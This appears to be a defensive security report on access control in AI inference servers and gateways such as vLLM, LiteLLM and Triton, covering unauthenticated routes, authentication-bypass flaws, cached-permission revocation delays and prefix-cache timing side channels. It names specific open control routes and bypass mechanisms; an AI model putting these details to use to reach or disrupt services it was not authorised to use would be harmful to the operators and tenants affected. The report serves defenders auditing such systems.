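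Suppose that a weakness $w$ has $N_w$ published vulnerabilities, that attackers are known to have exploited a share $e_w$ of them, and that each exploited vulnerability leads to $b_w$ breaches on average. The three possible rankings then sort by different quantities:

$$\text{flaws}=N_w,\qquad \text{exploited flaws}=N_w e_w,\qquad \text{breaches}=N_w e_w b_w$$

A thousand flaws in rarely used website plug-ins would dominate the first ranking but might add nothing to the other two. Two flaws in a remote-access product used by thousands of companies could dominate the third. Breach counts also include intrusions through stolen passwords, which may involve no software flaw.

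Missing authentication probably attracts attackers because they don't need an account to exploit it. Someone exploiting missing authorization often has to log in first, and the request may then look like a normal customer's, so victims may not notice it. A count of zero in CISA's catalogue therefore doesn't mean that nobody has exploited the flaw. These rankings also cover little of the code that providers write for their own services, because vulnerabilities in such code seldom receive a public record.

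OWASP, a software security non-profit, uses data from tests of web applications, which can include private ones. OWASP (2025) ranks broken access control first and reports that, on average, 3.73% of tested applications had one or more of the category's 40 weaknesses. Yet Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes OWASP as also saying that 100% of tested applications had some form of broken access control.

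The two figures probably measure different things. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a blog summary of OWASP's data, gives the average rate as 3.74% and the maximum as 20.15%. A maximum makes sense if OWASP calculated a rate for each weakness and then averaged the 40 rates. If the weaknesses occurred independently, an average of 3.73% would leave about 78% of applications with at least one:

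$$1-(1-0.0373)^{40}\approx 0.78$$

That is much closer to OWASP's second figure but still below 100%, so the claim that every application failed deserves some caution. Testers also checked for each weakness in only about 43% of applications on average.

The category ranks first partly because it combines 40 weaknesses, which makes it look larger than any single entry on MITRE's list. One of the 40 is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request. MITRE ranks that weakness separately, in third place.

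None of these rankings records speed as a cause. GCVE's *CWE-862 Missing Authorization*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 18,957 vulnerabilities of that type in August 2026. The first entry was for Weblate, a translation tool whose news feeds bypassed the permission checks used elsewhere and let unauthorised users read private change histories. A developer may have left out the checks to make the feeds faster or forgotten them, but the flaw would be in the same category either way.

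### AI services with no authentication

In May 2026 The Hacker News published an article contributed by Intruder, a company that sells tools for finding exposed systems. Intruder's researchers used public logs of website certificates to find just over two million hosts with one million exposed services. They reported that many hosts had no authentication, and concluded from the source code that this was because many of the projects leave it off by default.

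The clearest figures are for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. The researchers sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a connected model, and 31%, or about 1,600, answered. Across all the servers, 518 of the models were well-known commercial ones reached through Ollama, so a stranger could have used them at the owner's expense. The researchers also found more than 90 exposed installations of tools for building chatbots and automated workflows, in sectors including government and finance. Anyone who reached these could have changed the workflows or redirected their traffic.

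Intruder has a commercial interest in alarming results, and it gives no comparison figures for its claim that AI infrastructure was worse than any other software it had investigated. The 31% covers only Ollama servers with a listed model, not AI services in general. Servers that failed to answer may have been overloaded or broken rather than protected, and a search based on certificates misses servers that have none. The figure is good evidence that well over a thousand servers accepted a stranger's prompt, but an independent team would need to repeat the count with a different sampling method before anyone could treat it as a rate.

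The article blames the rush to release and adopt products. Leaving authentication off saves developers work and makes installation easier, but nothing in the article suggests that they did it to make the model answer faster, so these cases don't count as performance shortcuts. They look more like the mistake that Landwehr and colleagues considered perhaps the most dangerous, which is to assume that the surroundings are harmless or that security can wait.

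### Where to look first

The evidence favours starting with services that don't authenticate callers. Attackers are known to exploit this weakness, the Intruder scan found it in AI software, and an engineer can test for it from outside in minutes. The next step is to log in as an ordinary customer and test whether the service checks that customer's permissions for each function and stored object. Missing authorization ranks high in both MITRE's and OWASP's data, and the kernel studies suggest that careful developers overlook it too. This second test should include any routes that bypass access checks, whatever the reason for them.

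Command injection and memory errors account for far more of the known exploited vulnerabilities than missing authorization does, so security updates shouldn't wait for the access review to finish.

Performance shortcuts come later in this order because they explain few of the recorded failures. But the records contain little about inference services, where a shared cache can mix tenants' data even when every caller has a valid key. A scan from outside won't find that kind of flaw. Some other shortcuts are easy to find. vLLM's security guide already lists several of its links that lack access checks, and reading such a guide takes less than an hour, so a team can do that on the first day.

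## Listing every route to the model and the check on each

A proper inventory of routes starts from the running system and uses the security guide as a cross-check, because a guide covers only the routes its writers thought of and may contain mistakes. In one edition of their guide, vLLM's developers listed /inference/v1/generate among the routes that need a key, but later described it as a way to avoid the key. An operator had to check the running server to find out which was true.

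### Making the inventory

The finished inventory is a table with a row for each way into the system. An engineer can build it in five steps:

1. Start the system with its production settings, and ask each machine's operating system which ports are listening and on which network addresses.
2. For every port, write down the protocol and each URL path or function behind it, including those meant for administrators. Make this list twice, once from the running server and once from the source code.
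3. Name the object each route reaches, such as the function that runs the model, the weights, or another customer's request.
4. Write down exactly what the check on that route verifies. It may verify only that the caller has a valid key, or also that the caller is an administrator or owns the stored response.
5. Sort the rows by object. Mark every object that has both a checked and an unchecked route, and every object that has only unchecked ones.

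Each list in step 2 can include routes that the other misses. The list from the source code includes routes that somebody could later switch on with a single option, while the list from the running server includes routes that come from libraries and plugins. For instance, PyTorch by default opens a port on all of a machine's network interfaces, even when vLLM runs on only one machine. vLLM also accepts endpoint plugins, which add their own URL paths. A plugin can silently replace a built-in route by reusing its path, so vLLM's developers suggest reading the server's list of routes after start-up.

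Step 4 requires testing as well as reading. The engineer sends each route one request without credentials and another with an ordinary customer's key. These tests should run on a copy of the system that serves no users, because some routes stop the server or cancel requests in progress.

Sorting by object brings duplicates together. In an alphabetical list of paths, /v1/score and /score are far apart and look unrelated.

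### The inventory for vLLM

In the latest edition of the guide, the API key covers paths that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. The table sorts some of vLLM's routes by the object they reach.

| Object | Routes that need the key | Routes that need no key |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | /v1/chat/completions, /v1/completions | /invocations, gRPC port |
| Scoring and reranking | /v1/score, /v1/rerank, /v2/rerank | /score, /rerank |
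| Requests in progress | /v1/responses/{response_id}/cancel, /inference/v1/abort_requests | /abort_requests |
| Weights and adapters | /v1/load_lora_adapter | /update_weights, gRPC port |
| Pausing and resuming the engine | none | /pause, /resume, gRPC port |

Four of the five objects have both a route that needs a key and one that doesn't, so step 5 would mark them as bypasses. The fifth has no route that needs a key. An engineer who searched only for mismatched pairs would miss it, even though anyone who can reach /pause can stop the service for every tenant.

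The row for requests in progress shows why the guide has to be checked against the running server. The guide lists /abort_requests twice, with different conditions. In one entry, the path is available whenever the server can generate text. The other lists it as available with the --tokens-only option and refers everyone else to the version that needs a key. An operator can find out whether the path is available by looking for it in the server's own route list.

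A route that requires the key may still have too weak a check. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, and vLLM can load one while running if the operator has enabled this. Loading an adapter requires the same key as requesting a summary, so the key check doesn't distinguish an administrator from a customer. vLLM's developers advise using a proxy or network controls to restrict the adapter routes to trusted administrators. The inventory should list this route's check as "valid key, no role check".

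### What changed since version 0.16.0

According to the guide for vLLM 0.16.0, the key covered only /v1. Comparing it with the newest guide shows which routes gained protection. "Not listed" means that the older guide doesn't mention the route, though it may have existed.

| Route | Version 0.16.0 | Newest guide |
|---|---|---|
| /v1/chat/completions | key | key |
| /inference/v1/generate | no key | key |
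| /v2/embed, /v2/rerank | not listed | key |
| /cohere/v2/chat/render | not listed | key |
| /invocations, /pooling, /classify, /score, /rerank | no key | no key |
| /generative_scoring | not listed | no key |
| /pause, /resume, /scale_elastic_ep | no key | no key |
| /abort_requests, /update_weights | not listed | no key |
| gRPC port | not listed | no key |

Only /inference/v1/generate moved from open to protected. The protected /v2 and /cohere routes are new to the guide. Both editions list six inference routes that need no key, because /generative_scoring replaced /inference/v1/generate on that list. The number of control functions that need no key rose from three to nine, though some of the increase may come from fuller documentation.

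An earlier edition described the gRPC port as a service for generating text. The newest edition adds control functions that can pause the engine, start weight updates that the operator has configured, or shut down an engine that the service manages. The port still has no authentication. An operator who had recorded it as "text generation, internal use" would have an outdated entry after upgrading, even though no new port had opened. The inventory therefore needs repeating at each upgrade, and it needs to cover the functions behind each port.

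### Why new routes start out open

In the version that vLLM's developers publish with their documentation, the code that checks the key compares the request's path with the guarded prefixes. If the path matches and the key is wrong, the server refuses the request. Otherwise, the code passes it on. The exception is OPTIONS requests, which browsers send to find out what a server accepts. The code passes these on even if the path matches and the key is wrong.

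If a developer adds a route called /summarise, it therefore works without a key. Nothing prompts the developer to notice, because tests with a valid key succeed and customers who send their keys as usual see no difference. A plugin whose path lies outside the four prefixes also works without a key, unless it brings its own authentication.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a principle for this in 1975, separate from complete mediation, called fail-safe defaults. It says that access decisions should rest on permission rather than exclusion. They argued that if a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user will complain, but forgetting to forbid something goes unnoticed because the system keeps working.

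A proxy with a list of allowed routes puts this principle into practice. Let $R$ be all the routes the server offers, $P$ the routes that need the key, and $A$ the routes on the proxy's list. The routes open to a caller without a key are

$$R \setminus P \quad\text{without the proxy, and}\quad (R \cap A) \setminus P \quad\text{behind it.}$$

When an upgrade adds a route, $R$ grows. The first set also grows unless the new path begins with a guarded prefix, but the second set stays the same until somebody adds the route to $A$. For a plain chat service, $A$ might contain only /v1/chat/completions and /v1/models, both of which need the key, so the second set would be empty. If the operator forgets to list a route that customers need, the customers will report it within hours.

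The operator has to list full paths, because a rule that admits everything under /v1 would let customers reach the adapter routes and any function the developers add there later. The server must also accept connections only from the proxy, because a caller who can reach vLLM's port directly can bypass the list. The gRPC port needs its own firewall rule, since a proxy in front of the web port doesn't cover it.

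vLLM could apply the same principle itself by requiring the key everywhere except on a few public routes, such as the health check. The drawback is that platforms that call /invocations without a key would stop working. A proxy lets each operator decide whether that matters. Comparing a path with a short list should add very little time next to running the model, but vLLM's guide gives no measurement.

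### When the check and the router read different paths

A path check works only if it examines the path that the router will use. The vLLM flaw disclosed in June broke this condition because of a bug in Starlette, a Python web library that vLLM uses. According to *CVE-2026-48710* in OSV, an open database of software flaws, Starlette before version 1.0.1 rebuilt the request's address from an unvalidated header supplied by the caller. The router used the original path, which could differ from the rebuilt one if the header was malformed.

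Auditors from the security firm X41 D-Sec found the problem by reading source code, according to vLLM's advisory. MITRE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) gives the affected versions as 0.3.0 up to, but not including, 0.22.0. Version 0.16.0 is in that range, so the entries marked "key" in its column of the table were less secure than they look. The newer code reads the path from the request instead of from the rebuilt address.

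LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to more than 100 models, had the same flaw. According to its developers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), the access check could examine one route while the server ran another, so a caller without a key could reach management functions. The developers fixed this in version 1.84.0. They say most deployments were safe because a proxy or load balancer in front had already validated the header, but they give no figures.

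Both products used one string to decide whether to check access at all. A default-deny rule would have refused any path that the check didn't recognise, making the error harder to exploit. CISA added the Starlette flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in September, in an alert that viry.cz's *CVE-2026-59822* reproduces. The alert doesn't identify the products that attackers reached through the flaw.

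### Administrators' functions behind an ordinary key

Some LiteLLM functions checked the key but still let ordinary users do an administrator's work. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company behind LiteLLM, describe one such flaw, CVE-2026-35029, in *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's /config/update function, which changes the running gateway's settings, didn't check the caller's role, so anyone with a valid key could change those settings. This could lead to control of the server. Since version 1.83.0, the function has required the proxy_admin role.

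SEC Consult's *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*, an independent advisory, also attributes the flaw to a missing authorization check. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), the developers say that no setting works around it and advise operators who can't upgrade to restrict who receives keys. A service whose customers all need keys can't easily follow that advice. A proxy that admitted customers only to the inference routes would have blocked their access to /config/update.

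Dholakia and Jaffer stress that unauthenticated users couldn't exploit the flaw. This lowers the risk considerably for a company whose own engineers hold all the keys, but much less for a provider with many tenants, because any customer, or anyone with a stolen customer key, could have taken over the gateway that all the tenants use.

Two other functions lacked the same check. They let a user preview a connection to a tool server before saving it, and one kind of connection starts a program on the gateway's machine. NixOS, a Linux project that tracks flaws in the software it distributes, records that any user with a valid key, whatever their role, could use these functions to run commands on that machine. LiteLLM's developers fixed both in version 1.83.7, so an operator who installed 1.83.0 to fix /config/update was still exposed. Sorting the inventory by check would have grouped all three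 as administrative functions that require a key but no particular role.

Attackers used LiteLLM's preview functions. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue, and describes it as command injection. But these functions were designed to run commands, and they lacked a role check. The count of zero for missing authorization among exploited flaws may therefore be too low, since some cases may be classified by what the attacker did next.

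LiteLLM appears often in this record partly because people were looking for flaws in it. After an attack on its supply chain in March 2026, Dholakia and Jaffer hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway, and they also fixed flaws that independent researchers reported. Other gateways with no published flaws may not have been audited.

### A failed check that let the request continue

CVE-2026-59822 let callers in without a valid LiteLLM key. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Some MCP tool servers authenticate callers themselves with OAuth2, a widely used login protocol, and LiteLLM is then supposed to pass the caller's credential to them. According to the security company Corgea, the code was written to accept either a LiteLLM key or a tool server credential in the same request header.

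The gateway first tried the credential as a LiteLLM key. If that failed, the code could assume that the credential was for the tool server. MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the fallback then replaced the failed check with an empty identity and let the request through to the tools, even though the check had correctly rejected the credential.

This route would have passed a hasty inspection during the inventory, because its source code contains a key check and it may have refused a request with no credentials. To find the flaw, a tester would also have had to send an invalid key. That third request belongs in step 4 for every route that accepts more than one kind of credential.

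The developers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), confirms that the flaw could have let a caller list the gateway's tools, use them, and reach the services behind them. Version 1.84.0 fixes it. Operators who couldn't upgrade could disable the MCP routes or block them at a proxy. An allowlist that omitted those routes would have blocked them before anyone knew about the flaw.

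In an assessment dated 9 July 2026 in MITRE's record, CISA reported no known exploitation of the flaw. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. The attacks must have begun before that listing, so an operator who postponed the upgrade because of the July assessment had less than eight weeks to install it before they started.

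### Triton's alternate path

NVIDIA describes CVE-2026-24207, a flaw in its Triton inference server, as an authentication bypass that could lead to code execution, changes to data or disclosure of information (MITRE, *CVE-2026-24207*), but doesn't name the route. *CVE-2026-24207 (GCVE-0-2026-24207)* (2026), from Luxembourg's computer incident centre, CIRCL, gives the weakness type as authentication bypass through an alternate path or channel, which is a bypass route in this report's terms.

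All versions before r26.03 are affected, and NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) tells customers to install r26.03 or later. The bulletin also covers a second authentication bypass, which MITRE's *CVE-2026-24206* describes in similar terms but without listing code execution or data tampering as possible results. CISA's 20 May assessment of the first flaw recorded no exploitation, but such entries can go out of date quickly, as the LiteLLM case shows.

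An operator can't add the vulnerable route to an inventory without knowing what it is. Upgrading fixes the flaw directly. Until then, a default-deny proxy may help, but only if the route runs through the port that the proxy covers. Upgrading to r26.03 is no longer enough, because the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) reports later flaws in versions up to 26.06. Triton's shared-memory functions need separate checks, since a proxy that inspects only web paths can't determine which memory a request will use.

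### Why these checks were missing

Nothing in the developers' accounts suggests that they left out these checks for speed. In LiteLLM's configuration and preview functions, they most likely omitted them by mistake. Administrators rarely call these functions, and comparing a role with a required value takes almost no time, so skipping the comparison would not have made them noticeably faster. The MCP fallback existed for compatibility with tool servers that use OAuth2. NVIDIA gives no reason for the Triton flaw, so the motive remains unknown.

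It is less clear whether speed is the reason LiteLLM's /metrics route, from which monitoring tools read usage figures, is open by default. Operators have to switch authentication on, and until they do, anyone who can reach the route can read the figures. LiteLLM's developers describe this authentication in a post about how much time the gateway's request-handling layers take, but the post's subject doesn't establish why authentication is off by default. Developers may well leave such a route open so that monitoring tools work without further setup.

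Teams have a plausible performance reason to let some callers bypass the gateway, because an extra server adds to the time to first token. vLLM's guide doesn't document such a case. Its nearest example is the internal gRPC port, which a team might choose to save a step, but the developers don't mention latency.

A team that keeps a direct route should list it in the inventory with its callers and the time it saves. The team can then add a key check to that route, for example in a small proxy on the same machine as the engine, and measure whether bypassing the gateway still saves time.

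## Deciding how long a cached permission may be used

A gateway that checks permissions on every route can still admit the wrong caller if it relies on an old result. Gateways store results because checking each request from scratch takes many network round trips. In *How we cut LiteLLM's Redis round trips per request by 64%*, Kortam counted 22 round trips to Redis, an in-memory store that several servers can share, for one request whose key and team both had budgets. The user had to wait for 12 of them before the gateway called the model.

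Some of those trips served routing and response caching rather than access checks, and LiteLLM's engineers merged the 22 trips into eight without dropping any check. According to Jaffer (2026), a healthy Redis adds less than ten milliseconds to a request, which users don't notice. The delay to a single user is therefore a weak reason to store permissions for a long time, and the load that thousands of busy keys put on a database is a better one.

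A user's rights, the object or the firm's policy may change while the gateway holds a stored answer. A user may leave the law firm and lose her rights. A public draft may become a confidential contract while a retrieval system, which finds documents to add to prompts, still has the draft's permissions in its index. The firm may also decide to reserve the most expensive model for partners.

### Open files and the gap between check and use

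Unix checks permission when a program opens a file, not at each read or write, so an open file descriptor is a cached permission. In *The Flask Security Architecture*, Spencer, Smalley and colleagues call this a migrated permission and list other places where permissions are stored, including page tables, open connections between programs, and operations already under way. An inference service holds permissions in similar places, since a streaming connection or a request waiting in the scheduler's queue may outlast the key that authorized it.

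The general problem is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has changed. To exploit such a flaw in IBM's OS/360, a user had to change the file name in the short interval between the password check and the opening of the file. A cached permission extends that interval to its whole TTL, so exploiting it doesn't require precise timing.

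A file descriptor stays attached to the file that the system checked, so nobody can swap in a different one, but the permission used to open it can still go out of date. Using the same copy that was checked would have fixed the OS/360 flaw, but it doesn't solve this problem.

MITRE's catalogue lists failures of complete mediation as CWE-638. Security company Backslash's version of the entry, *Not Using Complete Mediation*, recommends cancelling cached privileges and file handles whenever roles, permissions or policies change. It also recommends caching access decisions as little as possible, but that advice is too general to help an engineer choose a time limit, such as ten seconds or ten minutes.

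### How Flask withdraws cached decisions

Flask, a research operating system from 1999, is the best evidence that a system can cache decisions and still withdraw them promptly. Its designers came from Secure Computing Corporation, the US National Security Agency and the University of Utah. One program, the security server, holds the policy, and other programs called object managers, such as the kernel and the file server, enforce it. Every program and object has a number that represents its security label.

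Flask handles a request in four steps:

1. A program asks an object manager for something, such as a change to a file.
2. The manager searches its decision cache for an entry that matches the program's label, the file's label and the permission needed.
3. If it finds none, it asks the security server, which applies the policy and returns a decision. The server also returns decisions on related permissions, such as reading the same file.
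4. The manager stores these decisions and allows or refuses the request.

When an administrator changes the policy, the security server notifies every object manager that may hold an affected decision. Each manager corrects its cache, then looks for migrated permissions, such as those in open connections, and reports back when it has finished. The server doesn't treat the change as complete until all of them have reported. Because messages can cross in transit, they carry sequence numbers, which let a manager tell an outdated decision from a newer one.

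The final report lets a policy require every manager to finish revoking one permission before the server grants another. This works only if untrusted programs can't delay the managers. Spencer and colleagues allow a manager to abort an operation already in progress, restart it with a new check, or wait for it to finish. Waiting is safe only if the operation can't delay the revocation indefinitely. By the same reasoning, a gateway could let a revoked key's current answer finish if the answer has a short maximum length, but should cut off an open-ended session.

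Spencer and colleagues measured the overhead on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro. A minimal message round trip between two programs took 13.5 microseconds without Flask's checks. The checks added 2% to that time when the kernel used a stored pointer to the right cache entry and 7% when it did an ordinary cache lookup. When the kernel had to query the security server, the round trip took 82.5 microseconds, or 511% longer.

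The team also compiled a small application five times. Across the five builds, the object managers made about 681,000 permission queries, and only 39 reached the security server. A call to the server takes 68 microseconds longer than a cache lookup, so sending every query there would have added roughly nine seconds to each build. With the cache, a build took 41.7 seconds, compared with 39.9 on the same system without Flask's checks, a slowdown of 4.5%. The slowdown rose to 11% when the files were in memory, because part of the work could no longer be done while waiting for the disk.

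Withdrawing permission for one open connection took 1.55 milliseconds, and with 16 connections it took 1.65 milliseconds. Most of that time was spent stopping every thread in the system, which a later design might avoid.

These results come from an unfinished prototype. Only the kernel could withdraw every kind of migrated permission, and the file server couldn't interrupt operations in progress. The underlying system took more than twice as long as FreeBSD on the same build, which may make the overhead of the added checks look smaller than it would on a faster system. Spencer and colleagues called the build test inconclusive and left open what effect frequent policy changes would have on the cache. Still, the message timings support their main point that most of the added time is spent asking the server, and the cache avoids nearly all of it.

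### When the network breaks

Flask ran on a single machine, where the security server could reliably reach every object manager. A provider's gateways run on many machines, and a network partition can cut them off from the database or one another while they keep running. The usual ways of ending a cached permission fail differently during a partition.

| Method | Longest use after revocation, network working | When a partition cuts the gateway off |
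|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The TTL | Stored permissions work until they expire. The gateway must then refuse everyone or admit callers unchecked. |
| Expiry renewed at each use | No limit while requests keep coming | Busy keys keep working, including revoked ones. |
| Pushed invalidation | The time the message takes to arrive | The message doesn't arrive, so the permission lasts until another limit ends it. |
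| Signed token checked locally | The rest of the token's life | Valid and revoked tokens both keep working until they expire. |

A signed token carries the user's identity, sometimes their rights, and an expiry time. The gateway verifies the issuer's digital signature without querying the database, so tokens are fast and keep working through an outage, but the issuer can't revoke them. To end a token early, the gateway has to check a list of withdrawn tokens, which brings back the lookup or requires a cached copy of the list. LiteLLM's *config_settings* lists a default life of 24 hours for the signed tokens its command-line tool uses. If a gateway relied on the signature alone, a token stolen just after it was issued would work for a day.

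For a gateway, the best choice is usually to push an invalidation message when a permission is withdrawn and also give each cached permission a fixed expiry. The message ends most withdrawn permissions within moments, and the expiry limits the damage if the message is lost. If replicas also confirm each withdrawal, as Flask's managers do, the operator knows which replicas have yet to act and can wait for the permission to expire on those.

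### How many requests a revoked key gets through

Suppose a provider runs 10 replicas of its gateway, and each stores the result of a key check for a fixed 60 seconds. A customer revokes a stolen key that is sending 20 requests a second, spread evenly across the replicas. They stored their results at unrelated times, so each has between 0 and 60 seconds left at the moment of revocation, or 30 on average. With $n$ replicas, $\lambda$ requests a second in total and a TTL of $T$ seconds, the number of requests wrongly served is

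$$\text{on average}\quad n\cdot\frac{\lambda}{n}\cdot\frac{T}{2}=\frac{\lambda T}{2}=600,\qquad\text{at most}\quad \lambda T=1{,}200$$

While the key is valid, each replica looks it up about once a minute and serves 120 requests in that time. The share of lookups saved is therefore

$$1-\frac{n}{\lambda T}=1-\frac{10}{1{,}200}\approx 99.2\%$$

Other TTLs give the following results for the same key:

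| TTL | Lookups saved | Wrongly served, average | Wrongly served, maximum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 seconds | 90% | 50 | 100 |
| 10 seconds | 95% | 100 | 200 |
| 60 seconds | 99.2% | 600 | 1,200 |
| 5 minutes | 99.8% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | 6,000 | 12,000 |

As the TTL grows, the percentage of lookups saved levels off quickly, while the number of wrongly served requests keeps rising in proportion to the TTL. But the load on the database can still fall considerably. With 10,000 equally busy keys, the database would handle 200,000 lookups a second without a cache, 10,000 with a ten-second TTL and about 1,700 with a 60-second one. A provider whose database can handle 10,000 lookups a second has little reason to choose a TTL longer than ten seconds.

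The replicas also stop accepting the key at different times. On average, the first rejects it after about 5 seconds and the last after about 55. A customer who tries the key once and gets a refusal may conclude that the revocation is complete while nine replicas still accept it. A revocation drill therefore has to send requests to every replica.

If each use renews the expiry, a key becomes less likely to expire the more heavily a thief uses it. Each replica in the example receives a request every half second, so a 60-second limit that restarts each time would not run out until the key's holder paused for a minute or something else removed the entry. Even one request every five seconds, spread evenly, would reach each replica every 50 seconds and keep all ten entries from expiring.

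Developers could introduce this flaw by reusing a general-purpose cache. Redpanda's *ttlru* describes a cache in stream-processing software that restarts an entry's TTL whenever a program reads the entry. That suits frequently used data, but if the cache holds permissions, each entry also needs a maximum age that starts at the last real lookup and that reads can't extend.

### What current gateways store, and for how long

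Portkey's *Cache Behavior* gives a TTL of seven days for API keys and most other settings in Portkey's AI gateway. However, the gateway checks Portkey's central system every minute for changed items and deletes its copies of them, so the next request fetches the new version. In normal operation, a revoked key should therefore stop working in about a minute.

If those one-minute updates stopped arriving, then under the documented rules the key would stay in use until the seven days ran out, unless it had an earlier expiry date. At 20 requests a second, that could come to about 12 million requests. The TTL restarts only when the gateway fetches an item again, not at each use, so it eventually runs out. A shorter backup limit, such as an hour, would still avoid nearly all the lookups for a busy key.

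For LiteLLM, the delay depends on whether the operator has set up Redis. LiteLLM's *What Needs Redis* warns that without it, a revoked key still works on every worker process except the one that handled the revocation. Key deletions and changes to budgets or team memberships take effect on the other workers only when their cached copies expire. The configuration guide lists no default expiry time for the key cache, so an operator who wants a firm limit should set one. The guide does list a default of ten minutes for access groups, which control what a set of users may reach.

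LiteLLM can also keep the stored key checks themselves in Redis, so that a new worker doesn't start with an empty cache. This option is off by default, and its documented purpose is to improve performance by reducing repeated database reads. Without it, each worker keeps 200 entries by default. If more keys than that are active, the worker evicts some entries and the gateway has to read those keys from the database again, which is slower but gives it more current data.

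The same choice between local and shared storage appears in Ory's software, which verifies API keys for other services. A revocation takes effect on all instances at once if they share a Redis store, but if each uses its own memory, the others may accept the revoked key until the TTL expires. Ory's *Caching and consistency* recommends a default TTL of five minutes, or one minute for faster revocation and 30 minutes for less load on the database. A caller can also request a fresh lookup for a single request. Gateways could do this for administrators' functions, which are used so rarely that the extra load hardly matters, and keep the cache for ordinary chat requests.

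Langfuse, which records and analyses what language-model applications do, also stores keys it has checked for five minutes by default. Langfuse's *Caching* explains that skipping the database lookup "significantly improves response times" when applications send in their records. Kong, whose gateway handles all kinds of web services, removes a stored key from memory when an administrator changes or deletes the key.

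Budgets are harder to cache than keys because every request changes them. Without Redis, each LiteLLM worker counts separately, so a limit of 100 requests a minute across four workers allows 400. Several workers can also approve requests at the same moment and exceed a spending limit before the database is updated. Operators can make LiteLLM check spending against the database for every request that has a budget, but the developers suggest in the documentation that they leave this off so that ordinary traffic doesn't reach the database.

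LiteLLM's default response to an outage depends on which check it can't complete. If it can't reach the database to verify a key, it refuses the request, and the developers recommend allowing such requests only inside a private network. If it can't reach the shared rate-limit counters, each instance counts locally and lets requests through, so ten instances could admit up to ten times the limit. These defaults are sensible, since a known customer who exceeds a limit does less harm than a stranger with an unverified key. But a provider that sells strict spending caps should change the budget settings.

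A slow store causes more trouble than one that has stopped. Jaffer writes that when Redis stops entirely, the gateway can switch to the database immediately. A failing Redis may still accept connections but take 20 to 30 seconds to time out on each operation, which can bring down the gateway. An access check therefore needs a short time limit, and the operator has to decide in advance what happens when that limit is reached.

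Long connections need their own time limit. LiteLLM closes a session on one type of two-way connection after an hour by default, and operators can set this limit from one minute to two hours. If a gateway checks the key only when such a session starts, the session's maximum length is in effect the permission's TTL.

### Measured delays for deleted Google keys

The measured delay before a revoked permission stops working can differ from the documented TTL. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon deleted a Google API key in each of ten trials, then sent three to five requests a second until the key stopped working. The keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. All of them gave access to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, so someone with a stolen key could have kept reading uploaded files and cached conversations during that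 time.

In the minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Many separate caches expiring at different times would produce this variation, but Leon couldn't see Google's internal systems to confirm the cause. When he sent requests from machines in the United States, Europe and Asia at once, Google rejected more of those from Asia.

Leon works for Aikido, which sells security products, and his ten trials are too few to establish a worst case. With a higher request rate, he might also have found servers that accepted the keys for longer. His tests of Google's other credentials are more informative. A newer kind of Gemini key stopped working in about a minute, and service account keys, which programs use to identify themselves, stopped working in about five seconds, so Google can evidently revoke some credentials quickly across its whole network.

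Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". As Leon understands it, Google considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security flaw. He infers that the delay comes from a design that spreads changes gradually to keep services fast at a global scale, though this is not a documented reason. He advises anyone who deletes a leaked key to assume it will work for another 30 minutes and to monitor its usage until then.

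### When the cache returns someone else's permission

A short TTL doesn't help much if the cache returns the wrong person's entry. Dholakia and Jaffer disclosed such a flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-35030. When an operator had enabled logins with JWTs, which are signed tokens, the gateway cached each user's identity under only the first 20 characters of the token. Tokens signed with the same algorithm begin with the same characters, so one caller could receive another's identity and permissions.

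OSV's *CVE-2026-35030* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10, although JWT login is off by default and most installations were never exposed. Since version 1.83.0, LiteLLM has stored the identity under a hash of the whole token. The developers don't explain why earlier versions used only 20 characters of the token, so there is no evidence that they did it for speed.

Kong fixed a related mistake in December 2025. According to its release notes, one of its authentication caches didn't separate realms, or groups of users. Flask avoids this kind of error by storing each decision under the program's label, the object's label and the permission. A gateway's cache key likewise has to include everything that could change the decision, such as the full credential, the tenant and the function requested.

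## Separating users in shared prompt caches

Prefix caches in inference engines can fail in much the same way as LiteLLM's login cache, whose key was too short to tell callers apart. By default, vLLM and SGLang look up cached blocks by the prompt's tokens alone, so one tenant's request can reuse blocks computed from another tenant's text. Reused blocks make the answer start sooner, which creates a timing side channel.

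### How the cache finds a match

The keys and values that a model computes for a token depend on every token before it. In "How do you do?", for example, the two occurrences of "do" produce different keys and values (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *I Know What You Asked*). If two prompts begin with the same tokens, however, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, and the engine can reuse them up to the first difference.

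vLLM cuts a prompt into blocks of $B$ tokens and gives each block a key. It computes the key with a hash function $H$, which turns any input into a short value of fixed length. If $x_j$ stands for the tokens in block $j$, the keys are

$$h_0 = H(x_0),\qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1},\,x_j)$$

Each key includes the one before it, so $h_j$ depends on the whole prompt up to the end of block $j$. The engine looks up $h_0$, $h_1$, and so on until it finds no stored block, then computes the rest. With 16 tokens to a block, a prompt that first differs from a stored one at token 1,990 can reuse 124 blocks, while one that first differs at token 5 can't reuse any.

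SGLang keeps its cache entries in a radix tree. Prompts with the same opening share a path from the root and branch off where they differ. The engine follows a new prompt along the tree until the path ends. A match can end at any token, so it shows more precisely where two prompts diverge.

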